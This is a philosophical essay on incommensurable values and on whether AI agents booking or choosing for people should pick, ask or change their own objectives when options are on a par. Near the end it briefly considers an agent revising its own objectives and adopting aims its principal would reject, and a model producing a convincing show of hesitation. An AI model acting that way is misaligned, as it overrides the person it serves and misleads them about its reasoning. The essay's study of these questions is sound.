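# Incommensurable values and AI agents that act on human preferences

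## What makes options incommensurable

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. The idea comes from value theory, the part of philosophy that studies what makes things good and how goods compare. Philosophers care about it mostly because it affects how people can justify their choices. People usually defend a choice by saying that the option they took was the best, or at least as good as the others. They can't defend a choice between incommensurable options this way, though they make such choices constantly.

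Suppose a woman asks an AI agent, a program that can search, book and pay on someone's behalf, to arrange a week away. She is the agent's principal, the person for whom it acts. The agent finds two trips that are better than all the others. The trip to Lisbon is cheaper, but Barcelona has finer architecture. She cares about both price and architecture and knows both cities, yet she prefers neither trip. She also isn't indifferent between them, as she would be between two seats in the same row of a plane.

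Standard decision theory assumes completeness, the axiom that a person who considers any two options either prefers one of them or is indifferent. The traveller does neither, so she has what theorists call a preferential gap. This gap concerns her attitudes, while incommensurability concerns how good the trips are, and one can occur without the other. She might lack a preference because she has not thought about the matter, or firmly prefer Lisbon although neither trip is better. In her case the two plausibly occur together, since what makes a holiday good for her depends so much on what she cares about.

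The literature usually begins with a weightier example. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student who, during the Second World War, had to choose between leaving for England to join the Free French and staying with his mother, who had already lost a son. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, point out that the student's problem does not seem to be a lack of knowledge, since no friend or expert could tell him whether duty to country outweighs duty to a parent. His choice has the same structure as the holiday. Each option is better in some respect, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. For Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, this structure makes a choice hard, so choices between desserts, haircuts or toaster ovens can be hard, as choices between careers can. In the broad sense, a hard choice is one with no best option because the leading options are incommensurable.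 Chang reserves the term for cases that she explains by "parity", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Weightier choices do deserve more thought, and nobody would delegate one like the student's to a booking program.

### Values without a common unit

The word "incommensurable" means "without a common measure" and comes from Greek geometry. No unit of length goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) retells the legend that the gods drowned Hippasus of Metapontum for revealing this. The diagonal is still visibly longer than the side, so lacking a common measure does not by itself make two things impossible to compare.

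Thrift and beauty also have no common unit, but a cheap trip and a beautiful one can still be compared. If Barcelona would use up the traveller's savings for the year, Lisbon is the better holiday for her. If Lisbon would save her only one euro, Barcelona is better. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) makes the general point that a very weak instance of one value can almost always be compared with an outstanding instance of another. So a difference in values is not enough to make options incommensurable, and incommensurability has to be a relation between particular options, with particular amounts of each value. Most philosophers have wanted to know about such options anyway, as Chang notes in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject.

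Options may be incommensurable even when only one value, such as pleasure, is at stake. The current version of *Incommensurable Values* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions John Stuart Mill's view that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, which might make two pleasures incommensurable.

Any such comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls the "covering consideration". The traveller can easily see that Lisbon is cheaper than Barcelona, but she finds it hard to compare the trips as holidays for her, all things considered. Chang allows the covering consideration to be just a list of everything that matters to the choice.

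Terminology in this field is inconsistent. *Hard Choices* uses "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit, so Chang can deny there that incommensurability makes choices hard. "Incomparable" is stronger than "incommensurable" as defined at the outset. Options are incomparable when no positive comparison holds between them, so that one can state only how they do *not* relate.

### The small improvement test

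Someone who says "I don't prefer either" may be indifferent between two options or may find them incommensurable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed a test to tell these cases apart. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* traces a similar argument about preferences to the decision theorists Leonard Savage and Duncan Luce in the 1950s. Luce credited Howard Raiffa.

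L is the Lisbon trip at its original price, L+ is the same trip for twenty euros less, and B is the Barcelona trip. The traveller judges them as follows.

1. L is neither better nor worse than B.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than B.

It follows from these judgements that L and B are not equally good. If they were, then L+, which is better than L, would also be better than B, and that contradicts her third judgement.

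The inference assumes that "at least as good as" (written "≥") is transitive, meaning that if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z. If L and B are equally good, then L ≥ B. Since L+ ≥ L, transitivity gives L+ ≥ B. If B ≥ L+ were also true, then L ≥ B and B ≥ L+ would give L ≥ L+, which contradicts judgement 2, that the discount makes Lisbon better. So L+ is strictly better than B. A person who gives up transitivity can therefore keep all three judgements and still call the trips equal. Larry Temkin has denied that "better than" must be transitive, for other reasons, but most philosophers are unwilling to give up transitivity.

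Incommensurability, by contrast, is not transitive. L+ is incommensurable with B, and B with L, but L+ is better than L. "About equally good" is therefore a poor description of the two cities, because equal options could replace one another in every comparison.

The test is reliable only if the improvement meets two conditions. It has to be big enough for the person to be sure that it is an improvement, so if she might not notice a difference of twenty euros, the test should use fifty. The improvement also has to count towards the same covering consideration throughout, because otherwise judgements 2 and 3 apply different standards. A large enough improvement, however, will decide the choice, so the traveller would go to Lisbon if the trip were free.

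### A ranking she cannot see

The test rules out equality only if the traveller's judgements are right. Perhaps one trip is better, or they are exactly equal, and she cannot tell which. This view, epistemicism, implies that judgement 1 or judgement 3 is false. It is attractive because other comparatives seem to allow only these possibilities. If two things have a length, one is longer or they are equally long. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* lists Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl among those who argue that natural language does not allow for incommensurability. People are also bad at comparing very different things. Donald Regan raised this point against Raz, and it makes a confident "neither is better" a little suspect.

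In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang replies with an example about taste. Somebody tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A more fragrant jasmine would taste better to her than the first one, but still not better than the coffee. The question is only which drink tastes better *to her*, so a hidden ranking would have to be a fact about her own taste that she can never discover. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that she could still be mistaken, because her memory of the coffee has faded by the time she sips the tea. Chang then replaced the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side, which can be compared without relying on memory.

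An epistemicist can concede that ignorance doesn't explain the dress case but maintain that it explains the career case, since people are often wrong about what would be good for them. The traveller's case falls between the two. She has authority over how much she cares about buildings, but she can be wrong about whether the hotel in Lisbon will keep her awake. Epistemicism gives a chooser a reason to inquire, because one trip may be better and picking now would be a guess. Inquiry takes time and effort, though, so even a convinced epistemicist will eventually stop and guess.

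### A comparison without sharp edges

John Broome thinks that the comparison is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are bald and some are not, but for some in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Applied to the traveller, his set-up compares the Barcelona trip with a series of Lisbon trips that range in price from ruinous to free. Barcelona is better than the ruinous Lisbon trip and worse than the free one. For the trips in a zone somewhere in between, it is not true that Barcelona is better, nor that Lisbon is. If the zone held only one trip, that trip would be exactly as good as Barcelona, but the small improvement test suggests that it holds many.

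There are two ways to describe the zone. It may be false that the trips in it are better than Barcelona and also false that they are worse. Raz and Chang both believe this of some options. Or both claims may be neither true nor false, which is vagueness. Broome argues for vagueness from what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than L, and not false that L is better than B, then L is better than B.

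Suppose the zone is one of flat falsehood, where it is false that either trip is better. Suppose also that its edges are blurred, since surely there is no exact price at which Lisbon becomes better. Near the cheap edge there will be a Lisbon trip for which it is false that Barcelona is better, but neither true nor false that Lisbon is better. The collapsing principle implies that this Lisbon trip is better than Barcelona. It is therefore not a borderline case, and the edge is sharp. Since the edge is not sharp, the zone cannot be one of flat falsehood.

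The argument depends on the principle, and Erik Carlson and others have produced counterexamples to it. Defenders of the view now rely more on its simplicity. They argue that everybody already accepts that some words are vague, so if vagueness can explain the traveller's judgements, there is no need to posit a further relation between the options.

Chang objects that hard comparisons can't be settled arbitrarily, as borderline cases of vague terms can. If two people disagree about whether Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, is "bald" or "not bald", they have no real disagreement, and each might as well have tossed a coin. But if they disagree about whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness, tossing a coin would be absurd, because they have something to argue about and will go on arguing. The objection seems right for the promise and for Sartre's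 student, but it is much less compelling for the holiday. If two friends of the traveller agreed on every fact about her and still sorted the cities differently, it is not obvious what they would have left to argue about.

Elson (2022), in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, argues that a person may pick either option when the comparison between them is vague. If it is indeterminate which of the two trips is best, and determinate that every other trip is worse, then no critic can truly claim that the traveller ought to have taken a different one. She may also keep deliberating for as long as it is worth the time and effort. Elson himself wavered for some time between a flight and a two-day train journey to a conference, but would think it a waste to do the same over two bunches of bananas. He does not take prolonged deliberation as a sign of incommensurability, since he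 once kept looking for travel insurance after finding what seemed to be the best policy. He adds that if reasons come from desires, the vagueness may lie in the desires. On some ways of making the traveller's wishes precise she prefers Lisbon, on others Barcelona, and nothing about her settles which way is correct.

### No comparison, or a fourth kind

Raz drew a blunter conclusion from his own test, that the options cannot be compared. This follows if better, worse and equal are the only possible relations between them. He also argued from the fact that most people would be offended if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought the offence makes sense because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money. In his view, a person who takes the money does not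 act against reason, but has chosen a life without that kind of bond. Even if this argument works for marriage, it does not apply to city breaks, because people can enjoy Lisbon without refusing to compare it with other options.

If options can be incomparable, it is hard to explain how anyone can choose between them rationally. Raz thinks reasons eliminate the worse options and leave several eligible ones, and a person then simply takes one. In his example, someone has to choose between a pear and a banana that do not compare. She wants the pear, and her wanting it makes the choice rational without making the pear better. In *Hard Choices*, Chang objects that if her wanting the pear mattered to the comparison, Raz has counted it twice, and if it did not, bringing it in now changes the question. Chang concludes that between truly incomparable options a person can only "plump", which means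 choosing without any guidance from reason. The economist Amartya Sen takes Raz's side, since he considers a choice justified as long as the option is no worse than any alternative. On both Raz's and Chang's accounts, the traveller is free to take either trip and, once the facts are known, has nothing left to inquire into. They disagree about whether her choice would still be an exercise of reason.

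Chang herself argues that Raz's inference needs a false premise, that better, worse and equal are the only ways in which things compare. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that the small improvement test shows they were not equally creative. Now imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he was clearly more creative. Chang thinks that one slight change in a single respect cannot turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not. If she is right, comparability holds at each step back up the line, so Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, a fourth must, which she calls being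 "on a par". In the later paper she describes parity as a difference in value that has some size but favours neither side.

The argument relies only on the claim about slight changes and does not assume that comparability is transitive. Chang restricts that claim to cases where people weigh one respect against another. When options are compared by a fixed rule, a slight change can make incomparable options comparable. One such rule is that a state of affairs is better only if someone gains and no one loses. Suppose you have 10 and I have 9 in one state, and you have 9 and I have 10 in another. The rule cannot rank these two states, but raising your amount in the second from 9 to 10 makes it better than the first.

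The chain argument's weak point is its assumption that one slight change cannot make the difference. The same assumption leads to the false conclusion that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chang answers that "comparable", unlike "heap", does not come in degrees, though she concedes that this may not be decisive. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, presses the suspicion that the chain is an argument of this kind. The case for parity therefore depends heavily on the coin-toss objection to vagueness, which was least convincing for small choices like the traveller's.

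If the trips are on a par, learning more about them will not settle which to choose. Chang thinks a coin toss is not appropriate either, at least between careers. A person is free to "drift" into one option, perhaps because it is the easiest, or to commit to it, an act of will by which they give themselves a reason they did not have before.

### Several rankings, all of them permissible

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, define incommensurability in terms of preferences. Many choices have no fixed rate of exchange between the things that matter, and a reasonable person may weigh them in different ways. Each permissible weighting produces its own ranking of the options. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ranking, and the two are equally good if they tie in every one. If the permissible rankings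 disagree about two options, those options are incommensurable.

This account explains the result of the small improvement test. Every sensible weighting ranks Lisbon with the discount above Lisbon without it. Weightings that give more weight to buildings rank Barcelona above both, and those that give more weight to thrift rank it below both. So Lisbon with the discount is better than Lisbon without it, but neither is better than, worse than or equal to Barcelona. "Better than" is still transitive because the ranking each weighting produces is transitive.

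The account also allows for degrees of incommensurability. Einstein and Bach seem incommensurable as examples of genius. It is somewhat easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, whose range was narrower than Bach's, and easier still to favour him over Schumann. Einstein clearly ranks above Salieri. In the simplest case, Hájek and Rabinowicz measure the degree by the share of permissible rankings that favour one side, and they call an option "almost better" if nearly all of them favour it. Unlike the other views, this account captures the fact that people hesitate more over some of these pairs than over others.

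Its main difficulty is explaining what makes a ranking permissible. A ranking is permissible if it would not be unfitting to have those preferences, and people who disagree about Mozart are likely to disagree about that too. Johan Gustafsson has also questioned whether the account can start from ordinary preferences, since the reasons for recognising a fourth value relation seem to apply to preferences as well. For example, it may be permissible for the traveller to prefer either Lisbon or Barcelona, but she actually has neither preference. On this account, she may adopt either preference and act on it without first making a special commitment, though no research into the two cities will show that she must.

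### Back to the booking

Suppose the agent books Lisbon. The booking would be justified if the traveller preferred Lisbon. It would also be justified if she were indifferent, and in that case any small advantage on either side would be enough to settle the choice. With a gap, the agent has neither justification. If it mistakes the gap for indifference, it will conclude that she prefers Lisbon once the twenty euros come off the Lisbon price, which she denied in her third judgement.

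The traveller's preferences exclude Lisbon at the old price once the discount is on offer, and they exclude every trip that is worse than both of the remaining two. But they don't determine which of those two the agent should book. If the traveller were booking for herself, she could still choose, and the choice would be hers whether she picked, drifted or committed herself. The agent has instructions to act on her preferences, and she has none between these two trips, so it is unclear what following the instructions would mean.

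## Arguments over whether a machine should hand hard choices back

An agent that finds no preference to act on could stop and ask its principal. Ruth Chang argues that machines in general should do this with hard choices. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) agrees with her that today's AI agents cannot recognise such choices, but doubts that asking is always practical or that every hard choice matters enough to ask about. Wang gives the example of the traveller's two cities and thinks simply picking one would be fine.

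### Chang's argument

Chang makes her case in the chapter *Human in the Loop!* (2024). Some technologists want a rule that machines may inform human decisions but never make them. Chang doubts that any government could enforce such a rule worldwide. She also thinks it comes too late, because algorithms already choose what news people read and who gets a mortgage. She therefore begins by assuming that machines will choose for people.

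1. Machines will make choices for people, as well as giving them information for choices of their own.
2. Machines that do this should share human values.
3. People face hard choices all the time. A machine that shares their values and chooses for them should face hard choices too.
4. Under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, it is always intrinsically permissible to toss a coin. In a hard choice it never is.
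5. So a machine that meets a hard choice should stop and wait for human input.

"Hard choice" here has Chang's narrow sense of a choice between options on a par. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Chang grants that some sophisticated systems already allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, and she would let a machine toss a coin in all of these cases. Someone who chooses under uncertainty is in effect choosing between two closed boxes. Reason can't guide a choice between incomparable options, and in cases of indeterminacy the chooser may make the vague concept precise either way.

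Anyone who explains the traveller's case by vagueness or incomparability can therefore accept the rest of the argument and still let the agent toss a coin. Chang's defence of parity was least convincing for small choices, so her conclusion is also least secure for those choices.

Chang uses "intrinsically" to mean that the way the options relate to each other never permits a toss. She contrasts this with outside considerations, such as which way of choosing would save the most time. Premise 4 therefore leaves open whether the agent may toss a coin because the fare expires in two minutes. The conclusion follows from premise 4 only with two further assumptions, that no such outside consideration applies and that the machine has no better way than a coin to settle the matter by itself. Chang's theory of commitment is meant to establish the second.

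### What a commitment does

Chang distinguishes reasons that rest on facts about the options from reasons that exist because a person has put her will behind an option. Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a report of a talk Chang gave in Oxford in February 2025, includes an example. Harry, Tom and Dick are on a par as partners for a woman. If she commits to Harry, she makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, but if she merely drifts into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with the other two.

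On this theory, people partly make their values by choosing. In a magazine column, *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), Chang asks how much financial security should count against satisfying work. One person will give up fancy meals to use her artistic talents, and another will accept drudgery for a big house with a garden. If Chang is right, neither discovered the right weighting beforehand, and watching their earlier behavior would not have revealed it.

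According to Cheng, Chang argues that even if a machine might predict that the woman will commit to Harry, the prediction can't replace her commitment. Unless she commits, the machine's values differ from hers, because it is acting on a reason that doesn't exist yet. Chang therefore wants the person involved however good the machine's model of her is.

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer objected that a machine that ignores hard choices will still get the easy ones right, and asked how much harm it could do. Chang compared the machine to well-meaning parents who decide that their child should become a doctor, marry a certain girl and move to a certain city. None of these choices is bad, but a child who always goes along with them becomes the person his parents wanted and gives up some of his own rational agency.

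The comparison is persuasive for careers and marriages, and perhaps for a long run of smaller decisions that add up to a way of life, but much less so for a single holiday. Somebody who drifts into a relationship can presumably commit to it later, and the traveller could likewise commit to a booking that the agent chose by flipping a coin. So a machine that picks for her does not always take away her chance to commit, though that chance may not be worth much after ten years in a career that somebody else picked.

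### A fourth output

Chang thinks people make two mistakes when they design AI: they neglect hard choices, and they replace values with things that are easier to measure. For example, an employer who wants the best candidate may build a program that favours CVs similar to those of current staff, and the program then marks down applicants just because they come from a different background. Chang thinks no such proxy will track a value across a wide range of circumstances. She recommends small, specialised systems that process evaluative facts directly.

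The mistake about hard choices arises when designers have several aims. They give each aim a weight, look at what the system produces, and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. Such a system has only three possible outputs: A is better, B is better, or they are equal. Chang wants to add a fourth, in which the machine leaves the decision to a person. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), she calls this the parity model of AI.

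Correcting one mistake would not correct the other. If candidates can be on a par, a system that measured merit perfectly would still need the fourth output. Adding that output to a system that measured merit badly would lead it to hand the wrong cases to the hiring committee and settle the hard ones itself.

Chang leads a project at Oxford that is trying to build the model. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the project as a one-year effort with simplified "toy" systems, funded by the British research agency UKRI. In the recruitment version, the program flags a hard choice and the hiring committee says which values matter most in that situation. The committee's answer decides the case and changes how the program handles later ones. The team is also building a prototype app, based on a large language model, that would help people work through their own hard choices and draw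 out possible commitments. ANU's announcement of an August 2026 lecture by Chang, *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, mentions progress on both symbolic and language-model systems. These descriptions give a fair idea of how handing back would work in practice, but they include no results on whether a program can tell a hard choice from a close call.

In the 2021 column, Chang wrote that AI should make no decisions for people if engineers could not get it to respect human values. *Human in the Loop!* treats such a ban as unenforceable. She now expects machines to keep choosing for people whether or not anyone fixes them, so the fourth output has become more urgent for her.

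### Choices that come before the first booking

The idea that parity limits what AI can do goes back at least to Goodman's *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Chang cites. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. Two numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other, so the function cannot represent options as on a par. Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve some choices, however intelligent it becomes.

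Goodman also thinks that parity undermines attempts to learn people's values from their behaviour. Suppose Alice, who cares only about taste, chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet. Under standard theory, we can infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty. If she likes pie better with whipped cream, we can also infer that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet. Neither inference is safe if the two desserts are on a par. Goodman directs this objection at the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes building machines that begin uncertain about human values and learn them by observing what people choose.

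Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. He cites a survey that found more than twenty-one definitions of fairness in the machine-learning literature, many of which conflict. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some natural demands are in general incompatible. One is calibration, which requires that if the program gives each person in a group of men or women a 70 percent chance of being a good candidate, about 70 percent of that group really are good. Others require that men and women get the same average score among good candidates, and likewise among bad ones. Goodman infers that some definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one of them, which engineers can then build into the program.

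The proof shows that a designer has to give something up, but that is also true of easy choices, so it does not establish parity. One definition might still be better for hiring, all things considered. Goodman's support for parity comes instead from the view that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, one over which people can disagree indefinitely with respectable arguments on each side. That view is plausible, but it concerns the concept in general, and a particular employer with a particular applicant pool may still have decisive reasons for one definition.

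Goodman argues more convincingly that an organisation drifts when it installs the default definition of fairness without deciding on one, and that drifting is a serious fault when the stakes are high. He suspects that research on algorithmic fairness has had so little effect partly because organisations do not want to commit to a definition unless the law makes them.

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) look for hard choices throughout the making of a system in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*. Developers decide which features of the world the system can represent and what it should optimise. Users, managers and regulators decide how to fit it into what they already do and how to oversee it. If the developers of the traveller's booking agent recorded prices and hotel ratings but nothing about architecture, the agent will easily rank Lisbon first. It will never reach the point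 at which Chang wants it to stop, because the developers settled the choice when they designed the database, probably without noticing.

Dobbe and colleagues adapt Chang's vocabulary to groups. They use "commitment" to mean a pledge that developers make to the people a system affects, about how they intend it to operate. They want developers to give those people channels for objecting, and they treat dissent as useful feedback because it shows that the current specification has a problem. They say explicitly that developers shouldn't make the choices on everyone else's behalf.

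Disagreement among stakeholders is a somewhat different subject from Chang's theory, which is about one person whose own reasons don't settle a choice. Stakeholders can disagree even if each of them has a complete ranking of the options, and a vote or a negotiation might end their disagreement but leave the options as incommensurable as before. Dobbe and colleagues do show, however, that a machine that stops and asks at the moment of choice will hand back only the hard choices that its design has left open.

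### Can somebody commit in advance?

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that engineers can't avoid interruptions by programming the commitment beforehand, at least if Chang is right about what commitments are. A robot has no will of its own that others must respect, so nothing it does can create a reason the way a promise does. If its designers program it always to take P over R, though the two are on a par, it doesn't recognise the choice as hard. The rule also doesn't settle new cases, such as a choice between P and a slightly improved R.

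They also doubt that designers have the standing to commit a user to a choice. Only the chairperson can run a meeting, and nobody can make the meeting's decisions before it takes place. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine exercises power over an election but has not voted on anyone's behalf. Similarly, a designer who writes "prefer Lisbon" into the booking agent has decided where the traveller goes without committing her to anything.

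The principal is better placed to decide, since the will in question is hers. She could tell the agent to take the cheaper trip whenever she has no preference. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that her settings may also run into incommensurable options, and that the robot would have to phone her if she were to make a particular hard choice herself. They accept that it could do this but point out that it limits the robot's autonomy. Their reply seems too strict for an ordinary booking. A rule that settles nine cases in ten saves nine phone calls, and if the traveller adopted it knowingly, it is hard to see what is missing. The worry is stronger for the Oxford recruitment program, where a committee's answer about two candidates will influence decisions about people the committee has never met.

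Laitinen and Sahlgren also think that parity makes hard choices difficult to detect. Because parity is not transitive, they expect that a program could not infer it from scores for each option and would have to learn it from a new kind of dataset, a very large one that recorded parity for each pair of options. They believe rival theories would be much easier to implement.

That difficulty is less specific to parity than they suggest. As the discounted Lisbon trip showed, incommensurability is not transitive, whatever explains it. The pattern also does not require data on every pair. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, it arises when several permissible rankings disagree, even if each is transitive. Wang builds on this idea by imagining an agent with several reward models that weigh the objectives differently. The agent treats a choice as hard when the models disagree. Wang leaves open the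 engineering question of whether this would work.

### Does it matter if the agent never notices?

Wang denies that machines must recognise hard choices merely because people do. Older software made decisions for people for decades without recognising any, and nobody seems to have objected, so it would be a double standard to hold this against AI. But Wang adds that the same defect matters more in AI agents, because they do more kinds of work than older programs with less direct supervision. This concession much weakens the comparison. A mortgage program applies one rule, which the bank chose and can inspect, whereas an agent that books trips and sorts job applications will make trade-offs that nobody specifically chose.

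A further complaint is that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and no existing AI system responds to reasons. A self-driving car may reliably avoid a route that would save a little time at the risk of killing a pedestrian, but, on Wang's view, not because it grasps why taking that route would be wrong. The complaint is a fair warning about language, but it does little to weaken the proposal, since an engineer could have a machine stop wherever its *principal* would face a hard choice and let her respond to the reasons.

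Wang argues that hard choices matter because of what goes wrong when an agent fails to notice them. The most important of these problems is the "blockage problem". Engineers often combine several objectives into one number by giving each a weight, a method called scalarisation. But for many values, no exact set of weights is correct. Nobody can show, for example, that efficiency and fairness deserve 50 per cent each. Any strategy that requires the correct weights is therefore blocked, unless it adopts an exceptional theory such as pure utilitarianism, which supposedly never gives rise to hard choices.

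More agreement among experts would not solve this problem. Suppose all experts in ethics were certain which values matter and agreed that several ways of weighing them are permissible. They could then all be completely confident that a particular choice is hard. An AI agent with one fixed set of weights would still report a winner, and to that extent would disagree with all of them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Wang is more careful in not inferring that options are incommensurable merely because the values lack a common measure.

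When several weightings are permissible, an agent that uses one of them never picks an option that is worse than another, because the worse option would rank lower on all of them. The traveller gets a good holiday either way, but blockage keeps her from learning that there was a choice to make. The agent reports that Lisbon scored higher, and she cannot tell that an equally sensible set of weights would have sent her to Barcelona. This is a minor loss for a holiday, but for a hiring committee or a health service it may hide the decision that people should be arguing about.

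The "untrustworthiness problem" is about how people regard an agent that finds no choice hard. If Sartre's student had formed a preference at once, we would think there was something wrong with him. Wang suggests that people will be just as wary of such an agent, and that this wariness matters because these agents are meant to decide on people's behalf. The example is good, but it is a thought experiment about a man and his mother, and people don't distrust a friend who immediately picks Lisbon over another city. Visible hesitation would also be poor evidence that an agent deserves trust, because a language model was trained on many accounts of people feeling torn and can produce a convincing one.

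Wang criticises Chang and Goodman for passing over language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Goodman's omission is understandable, because his paper came out before ChatGPT. Wang thinks a model asked about the two cities is playing the part of someone who is choosing, and has no wish to save money or see fine buildings. That may be right of a chatbot, but it matters little once the model has the traveller's credit card, because the model can book her flight to Lisbon whether or not it has any wishes.

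### Norms in place of preferences

If preferences leave gaps, perhaps AI agents should instead follow norms for the role they play. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), where they reject the assumption that human preferences are the basis of alignment. An AI travel agent, for example, would do what a good travel agent does.

Wang answers that blockage recurs, because norms for a role can also conflict. A travel agent, for example, should save the client money and also find her a memorable trip. When these norms conflict, there may be no correct way to weigh them. Wang adds that working out such norms relies more on experts than collecting preferences does, and is to that extent less democratic.

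The first reply is correct about norms that set goals, but roles also come with norms about procedure. A good human travel agent who can't decide between two trips sends the client both, with a note on the differences, instead of weighing them more and more finely. She might also reserve seats on each until Friday. A norm like that settles who decides without ranking the trips, and it would not appear in a list of the client's preferences about trips. Procedural norms can also conflict, since a good agent avoids pestering clients who are paying to be left alone. So Wang shows that role norms will not rid an agent of hard choices. They may still guide it better than preferences do when it faces one.

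### Asking, picking or changing objectives

If engineers solve the problem of detection and the agent knows that the choice between the two trips is hard, Wang thinks it will then face the "resolution problem". Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means deliberating one's way from no preference to a preference without learning any new facts. Wang and Chang agree at least that people can do this because they can reconsider their ends and reorder their priorities. Tossing a coin selects an option but doesn't resolve the choice, because the chooser still prefers neither.

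According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives as people change theirs. Some systems do modify their own reward models, but only within a procedure that human designers set for their own purposes. Wang makes this claim about current technology and admits that it is hard to prove that something does not exist. Chang goes further and holds that machines can never make the commitments that settle hard choices for people. Wang also mentions Swanepoel and Corks, who wrote a 2024 article on tie-breaking in AI decision-making, among those who have noticed that current AI does not account for hard choices.

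An agent that recognises a hard choice could ask a human, pick at random, or, if the technology ever allows it, revise its own objectives to resolve the choice. Wang declines to say which is best but offers considerations for deciding.

The fastest way for a machine to handle a hard choice is to pick an option itself, since asking a person can be too slow to be feasible. The planning software in a self-driving car selects a path at every time step, trading safety against comfort, progress and energy use, and Wang expects many of these choices to be hard. A car that handed each of them back to the driver would defeat its own purpose and endanger people. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses.

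Even when decisions must be made quickly, people can choose the rule for making them. Sharing donated livers widely gives the sickest patients in the country a chance at them, but longer journeys cost more money and put the organs at greater risk. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical American data. One of these policies ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. The researchers identified the Pareto-optimal policies, those that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, and left the choice among them to the policy community. Once that community has chosen, the algorithm ranks patients for each liver without further human input. Engineers already set the weights for self-driving cars in a similar way, but they tune them through test scenarios, and nobody claims that the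 result is a defensible ethical judgement.

Accountability is one reason for an agent to ask its user. If the traveller chose Barcelona, she is answerable for the choice. Wang notes that randomisation breaks the causal link between the agent's internal states and its actions, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility. But whoever installed the randomiser can still answer for having done so. John Danaher even argues, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that we should sometimes welcome it when autonomous machines leave nobody responsible. An agent that resolved hard choices itself might be a candidate for responsibility, and Wang counts this as a possible reason to build one. It is a reason only if AI agents can be responsible for anything, which Wang calls a big "if" and most philosophers seem to doubt.

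A coin toss is easy to explain to someone reviewing the decision later, as long as the agent recorded that both trips were eligible and chance decided between them. A choice made by an agent that revises its own objectives is much harder to explain. AI decisions are already difficult to interpret, and the reviewer would also have to work out what the agent was aiming at and when that changed.

Revision also carries the greatest risk, because an agent that can change its objectives may adopt ones its principal would reject. Wang points out that resolving a hard choice requires only small changes within set limits, but concedes that this may be a fine line to draw. Some trade-offs may also be for humans to make, even if a machine could make them. Picking is less risky because both options are eligible, provided the agent has correctly recognised the choice as hard. Laitinen and Sahlgren, who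 think that a coin flip is "worth a closer look", stress that condition. An agent with a crude idea of what makes a holiday good will flip coins over choices that have a right answer.

Revision has a more basic defect for an agent that acts on someone else's behalf. If the booking agent deliberated and came to prefer Lisbon, that preference would be the agent's, and the traveller's own preferences would not have changed. The main benefits Wang hopes for, accountability and trust, are speculative. Asking and picking are the serious candidates at present.

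Chang and Wang disagree less than they seem to. Chang objects to a coin toss justified only by how the options relate, so she could allow one in a car that has half a second to act. Wang doesn't object to asking when choices are few and there is time. They still disagree about cases like the traveller's, where there is time but little at stake, because Chang would see something wrong with letting a coin decide and Wang would not. How much a message would burden the traveller seems to matter more here than the theory. A short question with both trips attached takes her a minute, and she may turn out to have a view. But she may equally have hired the agent to avoid such questions. If she writes back "you choose", the agent has her permission to pick, but it still has no preference of hers to act on.

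## Deciding for a person and deciding as that person

A traveller who writes back "you choose" may want the agent to decide *for* her, which means choosing on grounds it must be able to justify to her later, such as her interests. Or she may want it to decide *as* her, which means choosing what she would have chosen, by her own values and reasons, if she had spent the evening comparing the two cities.

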